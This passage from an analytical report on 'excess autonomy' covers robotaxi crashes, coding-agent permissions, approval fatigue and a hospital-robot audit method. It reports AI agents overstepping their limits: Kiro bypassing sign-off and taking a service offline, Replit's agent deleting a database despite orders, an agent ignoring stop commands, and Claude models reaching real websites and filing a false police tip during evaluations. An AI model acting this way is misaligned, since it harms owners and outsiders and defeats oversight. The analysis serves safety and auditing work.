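At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in a Michigan office who advises the cars, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car then drove past the bus. This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which doesn't yet give a probable cause.

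The car requested approval and a human assistant gave it, so this wasn't excess autonomy. The software from the December recall might not have prevented the incident even if it had worked perfectly. Five other vehicles passed the same bus while it was stopped, and the assistant had no more right than their drivers to treat the signals as inactive.

A designer could require the car to keep waiting whenever its sensors detect flashing red lights, whatever the assistant answers. But then the assistant couldn't get the car moving if it mistook a parked tow truck for a school bus. Remote assistance exists for situations the software can't resolve, and an assistant who can never overrule the software is of little use in them. As a compromise, the car could ask a second assistant when the first one's answer contradicts the sensors, though this would make the wait longer.

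The second November recall concerns a Waymo car that was following an officer's directions at an intersection when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The car was then involved in a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) doesn't describe how the software made its decision. One likely explanation is that it stopped applying the officer's instruction once it could no longer see the officer, whereas a human driver would assume the officer was still there. If so, the designers had specified how an instruction begins but not when it ends, and the car resumed making its own decisions too early. That would be excess autonomy caused by an incomplete specification. If the software was supposed to keep track of the officer and failed to, it was a malfunction.

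### Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

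Cruise had designed its cars to pull over after certain collisions, including side impacts, so that they wouldn't block traffic. Engineers the company hired to investigate found that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. After a frontal collision with a person, the car should have stayed where it was.

The wrong classification was a malfunction, but Cruise had deliberately allowed the manoeuvre. It apparently hadn't meant to let the car move after a collision without knowing where the victim was. The test of imagining the fault repaired shows that a better classifier would have kept this car still, but a car that relies on a classifier to decide whether it may move will sometimes move when it shouldn't. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay put in more kinds of collisions, which reduced their freedom to move as well as correcting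 the fault. As with the greenhouse vents that opened in a frost, the designers had planned the fallback for one kind of emergency and it started in another.

Cruise lost its driverless permits in California three weeks after the crash. The DMV objected to the cars' safety and to Cruise's first account of the crash, which had left out the dragging. Cruise said it had shown officials the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that staff had tried to play the video over a poor internet connection and hadn't pointed out the pull-over when it failed to show clearly. In 2024 Cruise admitted to filing a false report with NHTSA. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

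### Uber's suppressed braking

The fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, is different because the software had too little freedom to brake. On 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a dark road outside a crosswalk. A human operator was behind the wheel to supervise. The NTSB, which had access to the car's data, reconstructed the last seconds in its 2019 report:

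| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The car's radar detects Herzberg |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | The software classifies her by turns as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discards her earlier movement each time the category changes |
| 1.2 seconds | The software recognises that a collision is imminent, and a one-second suppression of braking begins |
| 0.2 seconds | The suppression ends, an alarm sounds and the car starts to slow gently |

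The software kept discarding the record of the pedestrian's movement, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. It also had no category for pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk.

Uber had introduced the one-second delay because the software often detected hazards that weren't there, and braking hard for a false alarm can cause a rear-end crash. During the delay, the software was supposed to check the hazard while the operator had a chance to act. At 43 mph a car covers about 19 metres a second, so the car travelled most of the remaining 23 metres or so during the delay. Even after the delay, the design allowed full braking only if it could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, the car slowed gradually and sounded an alarm.

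The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off while its computer was driving so that the two systems wouldn't interfere. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in Herzberg's movement. The factory system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

Uber was therefore relying on one operator. It had cut the crew of each car from two people to one a few months earlier. The operator was watching a television programme on a phone for much of the trip, and looked up about a second before the impact.

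A working factory brake would have added a third factor to the machine's failure rate $f$ and the share $m$ that the supervisor misses. If $b$ is the share of the remaining cases that the brake fails to prevent, the rate of accidents is

$$f \times m \times b.$$

The delay raised $f$, removing the second operator raised $m$, and switching off the Volvo system set $b$ to 1. Each choice had a reason, and a reviewer who looked at only one of them could point to the other two safeguards as protection.

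Uber chose all the settings deliberately, so the case is a poor example of excess autonomy. It meant the car to drive itself on that road at that speed, with that much braking. One could argue that Uber meant the car to drive itself only under an attentive operator, and did not intend it to keep going without one. Nothing in the car enforced that condition, though the company had a camera pointed at the operator. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. Arizona prosecuted the operator but not the company, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, put a second person back in the car and left Volvo's braking system on.

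### Where drivers can use Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. Tesla's owner's manuals said its steering function was intended for controlled-access highways, which have no junctions or cross traffic, but the software let drivers turn it on elsewhere. Drivers died near Williston, Florida, in 2016 and at Delray Beach in 2019 when their Teslas, with Autopilot on, went under lorries crossing the highway. The NTSB found that Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads had contributed to the Delray Beach crash.

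NHTSA investigated Autopilot from August 2021 to April 2024 and reviewed 956 crashes. In about half, either the information was insufficient or the investigators attributed the crash to something else, such as another driver. They divided the other 467 into three groups:

- In 211, a Tesla drove into a vehicle or obstacle ahead that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had accidentally switched off the steering function.
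- In 145, the car left the road in low-grip conditions such as rain.

At least 13 fatal crashes apparently involved misuse that Tesla could have foreseen. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's "weak driver engagement system" did not suit Autopilot's "permissive operating capabilities". These counts don't show how many crashes would have happened if people had driven the same miles by hand, which Tesla's defenders consider the important comparison.

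Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add more warnings and checks on drivers' attention. The agency opened a recall query the following April, after crashes in cars that had the update. It was concerned partly that drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. NHTSA has also opened investigations of Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, which still requires a driver to supervise it. One, opened in October 2024, concerns crashes in poor visibility, such as fog or sun glare. Another, opened in October 2025, covers about 2.9 million cars and followed reports that cars had run red lights or entered the wrong lanes.

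Whether Autopilot had excess autonomy depends on who was supposed to set the limit. The manual described a narrow scope, but the software allowed a wide one. Tesla told the NTSB that operational design domain limits don't apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where to use it. On that view, the company intended the wide scope. The NTSB held that a company that designs a system for certain roads should use software to prevent its use on others. Other carmakers had shown that this was possible by restricting their systems to mapped highways.

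The NTSB recommended such restrictions to Tesla and other manufacturers in September 2017. Perhaps nobody at Tesla had thought hard about cross traffic before the Williston crash, but after the recommendation, leaving Autopilot available on roads with cross traffic was a decision. It is more accurate to criticise it as a bad decision than to call it an unintended freedom.

### Rolling stops

The rolling stop feature is the easiest case to classify because Tesla programmed it. From October 2020, test versions of Full Self-Driving could pass through a junction with stop signs on every side at up to 5.6 mph without stopping. The car could do this only if the software detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was good enough, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. Tesla also warned drivers in a menu that the car might perform rolling stops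 if they chose the "assertive" driving style.

An audit for autonomy beyond what Tesla intended would have found none, because the designers meant the car to be able to make rolling stops and the settings recorded this. However, traffic law requires a full stop. After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla agreed to recall 53,822 cars and disable the rolling-stop feature through an update. The company knew of no crashes or injuries. Elon Musk, its chief executive, replied that there had been no safety issues, since the car only rolled forward slowly when the way was clear.

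Musk may have been right about the risk at empty junctions, where many human drivers do the same. The objection is that Tesla had no right to grant this freedom, and showing that it did so on purpose doesn't answer that objection. Regulators also had a much easier job than with the school buses, because they could ask Tesla to turn off a named feature. Waymo's engineers first had to find out which combination of rules and predictions was making their cars move.

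### How safe are the cars overall?

The evidence suggests that robotaxis crash less often than human drivers, despite these failures. Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Rivers. In an earlier study of 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, Waymo's researchers found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than a human benchmark for the same areas. The insurer Swiss Re, in a study of 25.3 million miles with Waymo, found about 92% fewer injury claims.

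Waymo supplied much of this evidence itself, but the difference is so large that it is hard to attribute to reporting alone. Fatal crashes are too rare for a firm comparison. US drivers have a little over one per 100 million miles, and Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025. At the rate NHTSA reported in October 2025, about two million miles a week, another 100 million would take about a year.

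A low average crash rate can also hide a specific weakness. Suppose human drivers would have 20 serious crashes over some distance and robotaxis have one, a reduction of 95%. If a robotaxi also hits a road worker in a closed lane, the robotaxis' total doubles, but the reduction is still 90%. The fleet would still be much safer than human drivers overall, but a road crew could reasonably object to working beside it.

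The record on freeways is also much shorter than on city streets. The studies of 25.3 and 56.7 million miles cover a period before Waymo offered freeway rides to the public in California, and their results can't be carried over to roads where traffic moves at 65 mph. If Waymo was providing half a million trips a week in October and November, the 11 closed-lane entries in those months came during about 2.9 million trips, or roughly one per 260,000. Most of those trips may never have used a freeway, so the rate per freeway trip was higher.

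No entry on the November list caused a collision. But even if the 11 entries were independent, a collision risk as high as 24% per entry would still produce no collisions 5% of the time. Three of the entries happened on the same day, so they weren't fully independent, which makes the list even weaker evidence of safety.

Tesla's published figures are harder to interpret. The company reports that cars using its driver assistance travel several times as far between crashes as the average US car. But drivers have mostly used Autopilot on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, and Teslas are newer than the average car. The driver can also prevent a crash by taking over, so the figures don't measure how often the software would have crashed alone, which a regulator needs to know before allowing the driver to stop watching.

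## Why does a system's freedom grow in use, and why does nobody take it back?

A system can gain freedom after its release without anyone redesigning or retraining it. A user may click "always allow", or an engineer may give an agent a login for one afternoon and forget to revoke it. Most of the evidence comes from AI agents, because their operators can record which actions users approve and how often users step in.

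### How much freedom users give a coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands for a developer. By default it needs the developer's approval for each action. The developer can turn on full auto-approval. The files, tools and logins stay the same, but every action that used to need approval moves into $G(s)$, the set of actions the system can take without it.

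Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's products. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions turned on full auto-approval in roughly 20% of them, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

People relaxing as they gain experience may explain only part of that difference. The figures cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day. People who use a tool that heavily probably differ from the typical newcomer, and some may have wanted auto-approval from the start. Anthropic adds that some users may just be changing a cautious default to suit their preferences.

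The agent's longest stretches of uninterrupted work also grew. Anthropic measured "turns", which run from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models were the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the agent more or given it more ambitious work. The longest turns have become somewhat shorter since mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people went back from holiday projects to their jobs.

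Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how they supervised, from approving each action beforehand to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the reasons for the interruptions make the higher rate weaker evidence of supervision than it first appears. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some users stopped it because they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Users can interrupt an agent for reasons like these without ever considering what it has permission to do. Interruptions can also come too late, since the agent that deleted PocketOS's database took only nine seconds.

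Agents had less human supervision on more complex tasks. Among tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as one search or one file edit) by agents running on Anthropic's models, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

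Agents also ask for more access as they work. In 12% of the cases where Claude Code stopped itself, it did so to request missing credentials, tokens or access. Supplying a token gets the task finished, but revoking it afterwards is a separate job, and no step in the task prompts the developer to do it.

Anthropic hasn't published a newer series for auto-approval, but it later reported average use of 20 hours a week, based on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026.

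### Approval fatigue

If an agent asks for approval every two minutes during those 20 hours, it makes 600 requests a week. A developer who spent 20 seconds on each would spend three hours and 20 minutes a week reading them, and nearly all the actions would be harmless. Most people would start to skim. Researchers call this *approval fatigue*, and it means that $m$, the share of dangerous actions a human reviewer misses, rises with the number of harmless requests the reviewer has to read.

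In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how they decide what to let an agent do. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Practitioners said they considered the scope and risk of an action, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where the agent was running. They were fairly comfortable giving limited, low-risk access, but much less comfortable with sensitive data, privileged access or destructive actions. Trust and time pressure also affected how closely they looked.

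These criteria are sensible, but people need information to apply them. The practitioners mostly understood what they could see, such as file changes and logs, but were less sure what the agent did with data behind the scenes. A developer can read a command correctly and still not know what it will affect. The study also relies on people's descriptions of their own habits, which may be flattering. Salerno and colleagues cite eye-tracking research in which code reviewers behaved differently from how they said they would. The interviewees came partly from the researchers' own network, and nine of the 18 worked in Sweden.

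In an experiment by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues summarise, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Each person either approved every action, left the review to an automated model, or wrote policies in advance about which consequences to allow. The policies blocked less overreach than either of the other arrangements. A human had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions at the time.

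That last result matters to anyone who later tries to work out what people intended, because a log would record those actions as authorised even though the people in the experiment were supposed to stop them. The policies' poor results are also a warning, because writing limits in advance is the obvious alternative to clicking through hundreds of requests. Whoever writes such a policy has to foresee how an agent will overreach, which is difficult because its next step is hard to predict.

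Approvals can also become training data. Salerno and colleagues describe Hedwig, which uses developers' decisions and feedback to learn when a coding agent should ask for input, and another system that uses people's past choices to predict whether they would allow access to data. Both could spare users many pointless requests. But if a tired developer approved the last 200 file deletions without reading them, a program that learns from approvals may infer that the developer wants file deletions approved and allow them from then on. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems not treat repeated approval as a stable preference, and that they keep what an agent is allowed to do separate from what the user meant it to do. The second recommendation makes the same distinction as the one between $G(s)$ and $I(s)$.

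### Permissions that outlast their purpose

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures. In 453 of them, a person was involved in each contribution the agent made. In the other 242, the agent made and acted on decisions itself while the person delegated, approved or observed. The paper also sorts the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, and one incident can belong to several.

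They call one of the 12 "overextension of delegated authority", in which a permission that users grant for one purpose gradually extends to others. Their main example is Amazon's coding agent Kiro, which was assigned to fix a bug in 2025 and had inherited an engineer's elevated access. It bypassed the two-person sign-off that Amazon required for changes to live systems and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. The engineer presumably needed that access for other work, and the sign-off rule limited how the engineer used it, but the agent received the access without that limit.

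In another of their examples, people did take access back. Microsoft Copilot kept returning material from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private, because cached copies remained. An owner who checked a repository's settings would have seen that it was private. Withdrawing access to information works only if it also covers the copies, and an agent that keeps notes or a memory routinely makes copies.

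People also try to take freedom back by telling an agent to stop, but this leaves its permissions in place. In July 2025 a company founder explicitly told Replit's coding agent not to change anything, and the agent deleted the company's production database. Another agent, built on software called OpenClaw, kept deleting a user's emails in bulk despite repeated commands to stop. In both cases the instruction narrowed $I(s)$ but left $G(s)$ unchanged, which increased the excess autonomy the user was trying to reduce.

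The most common failure of this kind in the collection is what Wang and colleagues call a boundary violation, in which an agent does more than the user thought they had delegated. It appears in 261 of the 695 incidents, and in just under 38% of both the closely supervised incidents (170 of 453) and the more autonomous ones (91 of 242), but the consequences differ. In a closely supervised case, a student asked an image generator to make her headshot look more professional and it lightened her skin. In a more autonomous case, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs and it bought a dozen for about $31.

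The equal shares don't show that close supervision is useless, because the databases contain only reported failures, and Wang and colleagues decline to draw conclusions from the sizes of their counts. Their search also missed some incidents that are in the databases. When they checked 280 of the 2,775 entries it had passed over, 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, the full set would add about 230 incidents. More importantly, a forgotten permission enters an incident database only after it has caused harm, so permissions that haven't yet done so, like the shop agent's ability to issue refunds, are missing.

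### What Anthropic found in its own tests

In autumn 2026, Anthropic published two accounts of its models taking unrequested actions on other people's systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet.

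This is a very clear case of excess autonomy, because the granted scope included internet access that the documented scope excluded, and nobody had intended the difference. It also lasted. One of the incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, when it was collecting transcripts to share with the evaluation group METR and came across a set that its earlier search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe.

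Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes less serious actions of four kinds:

- running commands on a server through a basic flaw in its software
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- reaching data that a site had restricted by token or by fee
- getting around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

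Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified each agency involved.

In some of these tests, Anthropic had allowed internet access deliberately. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Anthropic had extended its search to tests in which it enables access so that it can grade Claude on realistic tasks. Such access isn't excess autonomy in itself, but an agent that can use the live web can submit almost any public form on it, so the permission is as coarse as the one the dentist's booking program had. The first and third kinds of action extend the problem because, as at PocketOS, a list of the agent's tools and logins understates $G(s)$. A more capable model may find more unlisted openings with the same tools.

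In the best-documented case, a Claude model submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July (Wilson, 2026, *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder*). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Those 81 days include both the time Anthropic took to find the submission and the time it took to tell the police. The police were unlikely to notice the problem themselves, because the tip had gone to spam and looked much like any other false tip.

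Anthropic didn't publish the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred, so nobody outside the company can calculate a rate. The search for incidents began in July 2026 and was still under way in October. Anthropic is unusually well placed to find them, because it keeps transcripts of its tests and has the staff to search them. A small firm that gives an agent a login with broad permissions may keep no record that would reveal a similar action.

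Anthropic then took the freedom back by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. The company says the tools blocked every case in the report. This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because the developers already knew about those cases. Anthropic could withdraw the access in one decision because it owned the models and ran the tests, and no customer lost a service. Few organisations that use agents in their daily business are in that position.

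### A clean record looks like proof

An agent that has worked for months without trouble seems to have earned its permissions. The inference is weaker than it feels. If each session independently has a probability $p$ of going badly wrong, the highest $p$ that $n$ clean sessions leave reasonably possible, at the usual 95% confidence, solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{which gives roughly} \quad p = \frac{3}{n}.$$

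For the developer with 750 sessions, that is 0.4%, or one session in 250. At five sessions a day, the record alone can't rule out a serious failure every 50 days, though the real rate may be far lower.

The calculation also favors the agent because it assumes that future sessions will resemble past ones, while users tend to attempt harder work as they gain confidence. If the developer approved each action by hand in the early sessions, the agent's record has the same flaw as the record of the pharmacist's stock program.

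A clean record also makes people supervise a system less. Wang and colleagues include the case of a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot routinely for months. The driver's hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of the fatal 37-minute trip.

### Someone else pays

Economists use *moral hazard* for the tendency to take more risk when other people bear part of the cost. Suppose a broad permission saves a team £20 a month, and each month there is a 1% chance that the agent uses it to cause £10,000 of damage. The expected damage is £100 a month, so the permission isn't worth keeping. But if the team would bear only a tenth of the damage, its own expected cost is £10, and from its point of view the permission is a bargain. In general, a team that gains $b$ and bears a share $s$ of a loss $L$ with probability $p$ does well to keep any permission for which

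$$b > s \times p \times L,$$

although everyone together is better off only when $b > p \times L$. The smaller $s$ is, the more harmful permissions pass the team's test.

The incidents fit this pattern. The customers who lost the service that Kiro took offline had never dealt with Kiro, and the Philadelphia police hadn't agreed to take part in an evaluation. Wang and colleagues found other incidents in which an autonomous agent harmed people who had never used it. A company can raise $s$ by charging the damage to the team that granted the permission, but this does little for outsiders unless the company also compensates them.

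Moral hazard can't be the whole explanation, because people who would bear the full loss themselves also keep dangerous permissions when they don't know about them or don't expect them to matter. PocketOS and the founder who used Replit both lost their own databases. They would presumably have removed the permission if they had thought about it.

### Nobody has the job of taking it back

When an agent lacks a permission, a task fails and somebody asks for the permission, usually with a deadline to meet. Nobody has a similar reason or deadline to remove it later. The engineer who asked for it has moved on to another project, and the administrator who granted it doesn't know whether the work is finished. The security team could remove it but would get the blame if something broke.

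If an agent receives $\lambda$ new permissions a month and each lasts $T$ months on average, the number it holds at any time settles at about

$$N = \lambda \times T.$$

An agent that gains two permissions a month holds about six if each expires after three months. If they never expire, it holds 24 after one year and 48 after two, even if every one was granted with care. With an expiry date, the person who still needs a permission has to ask for it again, and that person knows what it is for. This creates more approval requests, which tired reviewers may grant without reading, and the expiry achieves nothing if somebody renews the permission automatically.

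Assigning responsibility for extra freedom is even harder when it doesn't come from a permission. Nobody would think to put an expiry date on a manager's decision to stop checking orders, or on the small changes that accumulate in a lender's approval rules. An administrator can list an agent's access tokens in a minute, but no system records which checks people have stopped doing.

### Taking access away breaks things

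Removing a permission that an agent needs causes a visible failure, often within hours, while removing an unneeded one has no visible benefit. An administrator who can't tell which permissions are needed therefore has good reason to leave them all in place, at least if colleagues complain about failures and give no credit for preventing accidents.

Restricting a system is more disruptive when the controls are coarse. Figma, a design company, had an AI feature that repeatedly produced copies of Apple's weather app from generic requests. The company disabled the feature because, as Wang and colleagues point out, no narrower restriction was available. Anthropic's decision was somewhat blunt too, since it cut live internet access for every internal evaluation, including those that had caused no trouble. Wang and colleagues conclude that users need controls between full delegation and doing the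 work by hand. Salerno and colleagues cite a comparison of five commercial agents which found that users often had to choose between burdensome manual approval and automatic decisions by a language model.

Salerno and colleagues suggest a finer control, in which the software lets a user who rejects an action say whether they object to that particular command or to the whole approach. If a developer refuses to let an agent delete a folder, and the agent takes this as an objection to the particular command, it may look for another way to empty the folder. The developer has then withdrawn one action from $G(s)$, but the agent can still get the same result.

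An owner has no reason to revisit a permission that never causes trouble, and the longer it stays, the more other work comes to depend on it. It is therefore easiest to remove right after the task that needed it, even though nobody has evidence yet that keeping it is dangerous.

### Many agents have less freedom than they could use

None of this shows that agents in general have too much freedom, and some of the best evidence suggests they don't. Anthropic classified 998,481 tool calls from its customers' agents. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible. The figures for human involvement are upper bounds because the classifying model sometimes detected a person where there was none, but Anthropic can't see every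 check its customers carry out later.

Anthropic argues that models could handle more autonomy than people let them exercise, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". Among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, whereas even the 99.9th percentile Claude Code turn lasted only about 42 minutes.

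As Anthropic concedes, the two figures in the last comparison measure different things. METR's five hours is the time a person would need, and an agent may do the same work much faster. METR also tests models where mistakes have no consequences. A 50% success rate is a useful measure of progress, but few people would leave an agent unsupervised with a live database at that rate. The staff figures are better evidence, though they come from people who know the product unusually well.

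Advertising can make deployed systems look more autonomous than they are. Suppose a hospital buys an "autonomous" agent for writing referral letters but requires a doctor to sign each one. The agent only drafts the letters, so a researcher who relied on the advertising would overstate its freedom to send them. But if the hospital also gave it a login that can edit any patient's record, the agent has too much freedom to change records, and the doctor who signs the letters won't notice.

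A system can therefore have both the overhang and the excess. Anthropic's argument is mostly about how long an agent works before somebody steps in, while excess autonomy is often about what the agent can reach during that time. A developer who interrupts an agent every minute may still have given it an administrator's login. That developer could reasonably both let the agent run longer and give it a login with fewer permissions.

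Anthropic also argues against requiring a human to approve every action, saying this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The research on fatigue supports this. Anthropic instead asks whether people can intervene when it matters. If an action takes nine seconds and can't be undone, they have to approve it beforehand. Such requests could be rare. If 0.8% of actions were irreversible, the developer with 600 requests a week would get only about five.

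Suppose three of the 600 actions are dangerous, and a developer who has to read all 600 requests misses half of the dangerous ones. On average, 1.5 get through. Now suppose the developer reads only the requests for the five irreversible actions, which include two of the dangerous ones. If a rested developer misses 5% of those, an average of 1.1 dangerous actions get through, including the third one, which nobody reviewed but somebody can still undo. Sorting the actions correctly is difficult because whether an action is reversible can depend on how the agent carries it out, as it did at Railway.

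## How can an audit find excess autonomy before a system is used?

Before a system goes into use, nobody's work depends on its permissions, so taking one away costs little. An auditor at this stage has no operating record to study, but can compare what the system is able to do with what people meant it to do. The audit has five steps:

1. Record the intended scope in writing.
2. List every actuator, tool, credential and learning channel.
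3. Derive the granted scope from the configuration and code.
4. Compare the two scopes.
5. Remove, limit or knowingly accept each item of excess.

Suppose an eight-floor hospital is about to start using a robot to deliver medicines from the pharmacy on floor 2 to wards on floors 3 and 4.

### From intention to inventory

The auditor should ask what the robot is for before looking at its settings, because someone who has just learned that the robot can open every door may decide it was always meant to. A workshop paper, *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, divides the description of a system into what it must do, where and how, and warns that a complete description may not be possible in an open environment. The auditor can therefore sort the answers into things the hospital wants, things it rules out and things nobody has considered. The hospital probably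 hasn't considered whether the robot may share a lift with a patient in bed, for example, and has to decide before the comparison can cover it.

The supplier and the hospital may also intend different things. The supplier may have designed the robot for level corridors, while this hospital has a ramp between its old and new wings. For cars, HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance Framework* (2023) separates the operational design domain from a "target operating domain", which represents the real deployment, because the two may differ.

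Auditors should build the inventory by examining the machine itself, because a list copied from the specification covers only the documented scope. The inventory includes the wheels and drawer locks, every network connection, every way the robot's software, map or stored notes can change, and every password or token stored on the robot, even those nobody assigned to it. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database, for example, found its token in an unrelated file.

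For each item, the auditor then works out the most it permits. The robot's settings file lists 18 doors, but the hospital's door system controls which doors the robot's credential opens. That system places no restrictions on the credential, so it opens all 140 doors in the building. The auditor can check this in a minute by trying the credential on a door on floor 7.

The auditor also has to examine the version that the hospital will use. Boeing's safety analysis of MCAS relied on superseded requirements. Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) write in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* that one of the methods they used on a hospital robot, an analysis of its design, loses much of its value if the finished product departs from that design.

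### Comparing the scopes

In this example, the hospital has run two weeks of trials with one robot, so the exercised scope covers only those trials.

| Item | Intended | Documented | Granted | Exercised | Auditor's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | The 18 doors on its routes | All 31 doors on floors 2 to 4 | All 140 doors in the building | 11 doors | Remove: replace the credential with one for 18 doors |
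| Lift calls | About 12 an hour | "Uses the lifts" | Any number | At most 9 an hour | Limit: one open call at a time, 20 an hour |
| Lift destinations | Floors 2 to 4 | Floors 2 to 4 | All eight floors | Floors 2 to 4 | Accept for six months, until the lift software can restrict floors |
| Map | Learn about temporary obstacles on its routes | "Updates automatically" | Any change from any robot on the network, including to no-go areas | None from other robots | Limit: obstacle reports only, which expire after an hour |

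The door credential gives the robot access to $140 - 18 = 122$ doors that it doesn't need. An auditor who compared the credential with the documents alone would have found only 109 of them and left the robot with access to the other 13.

The trials couldn't have revealed the problem with the map, because there was no other robot to learn from. Once the robot is in service, it will share a network with a cleaning contractor's machines, which work all over the building at night. One of them could add a route through the kitchens or delete a no-go area around the operating theatres. The auditor doesn't cut the channel completely, because a report of a wet floor on ward 3 is useful whichever robot sends it. If the robot also learned from a reward, the auditor could add the reward comparison and hidden-incentive tests.

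The hospital's head of facilities signs an acceptance of the lift destinations, with a reason and an end date, which turns the excess into a freedom granted on purpose. The hospital should also name somebody who can withdraw the permission early. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) looked for such people in AI companies' published safety frameworks and related documents. They found a named role with authority to expand a model's deployment, but none with authority to contract it. Companies may have such a person without disclosing it.

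### Working back from the harm

The comparison doesn't rank the items, and it misses intended actions that do harm in certain circumstances. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) covers these actions by starting from the worst outcomes. It is a form of hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways a system could cause harm, and it doesn't assume that a component has to break first.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) includes a clear case of excess autonomy. During a planned test, a US Navy pilot tried to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft in front. Apparently nobody knew that the software could substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead, with every component working as designed.

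The method has four steps, and the auditor identifies both the losses and the hazards in the first. An auditor could apply the method to one of the robot's actions, calling a lift, as follows.

**Losses and hazards.** A *loss* is anything the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as the death of a patient. A *hazard* is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions. For the lifts, one hazard is that the robots leave no lift both free and within reach. This does no harm on a quiet afternoon, but the worst condition is a patient who has to get to theatre at once. Inverting the hazard gives the constraint that the robots must always leave a lift free and within reach. A further constraint is that if the robots do tie up every lift, staff must be able to free one immediately.

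Leveson and Thomas advise against describing a hazard with words like "unsafe" and "unintended", because they don't specify a condition anyone could check. "The robot has unintended autonomy" would not qualify as a hazard for this reason. An auditor can use STPA to find ways a system could cause harm, but still has to ask whether anyone meant the system to have the freedom that each one depends on.

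**Control structure.** The analyst draws a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands going down and feedback coming up. A porter supervises the fleet software, the fleet software gives jobs to the robot, and the robot sends calls to the lift controller. The lift controller reports where each lift is, but not whether someone is waiting with a patient.

**Unsafe control actions.** The analyst asks how each command could lead to a hazard, in four ways:

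| How the command goes wrong | The robot's lift call |
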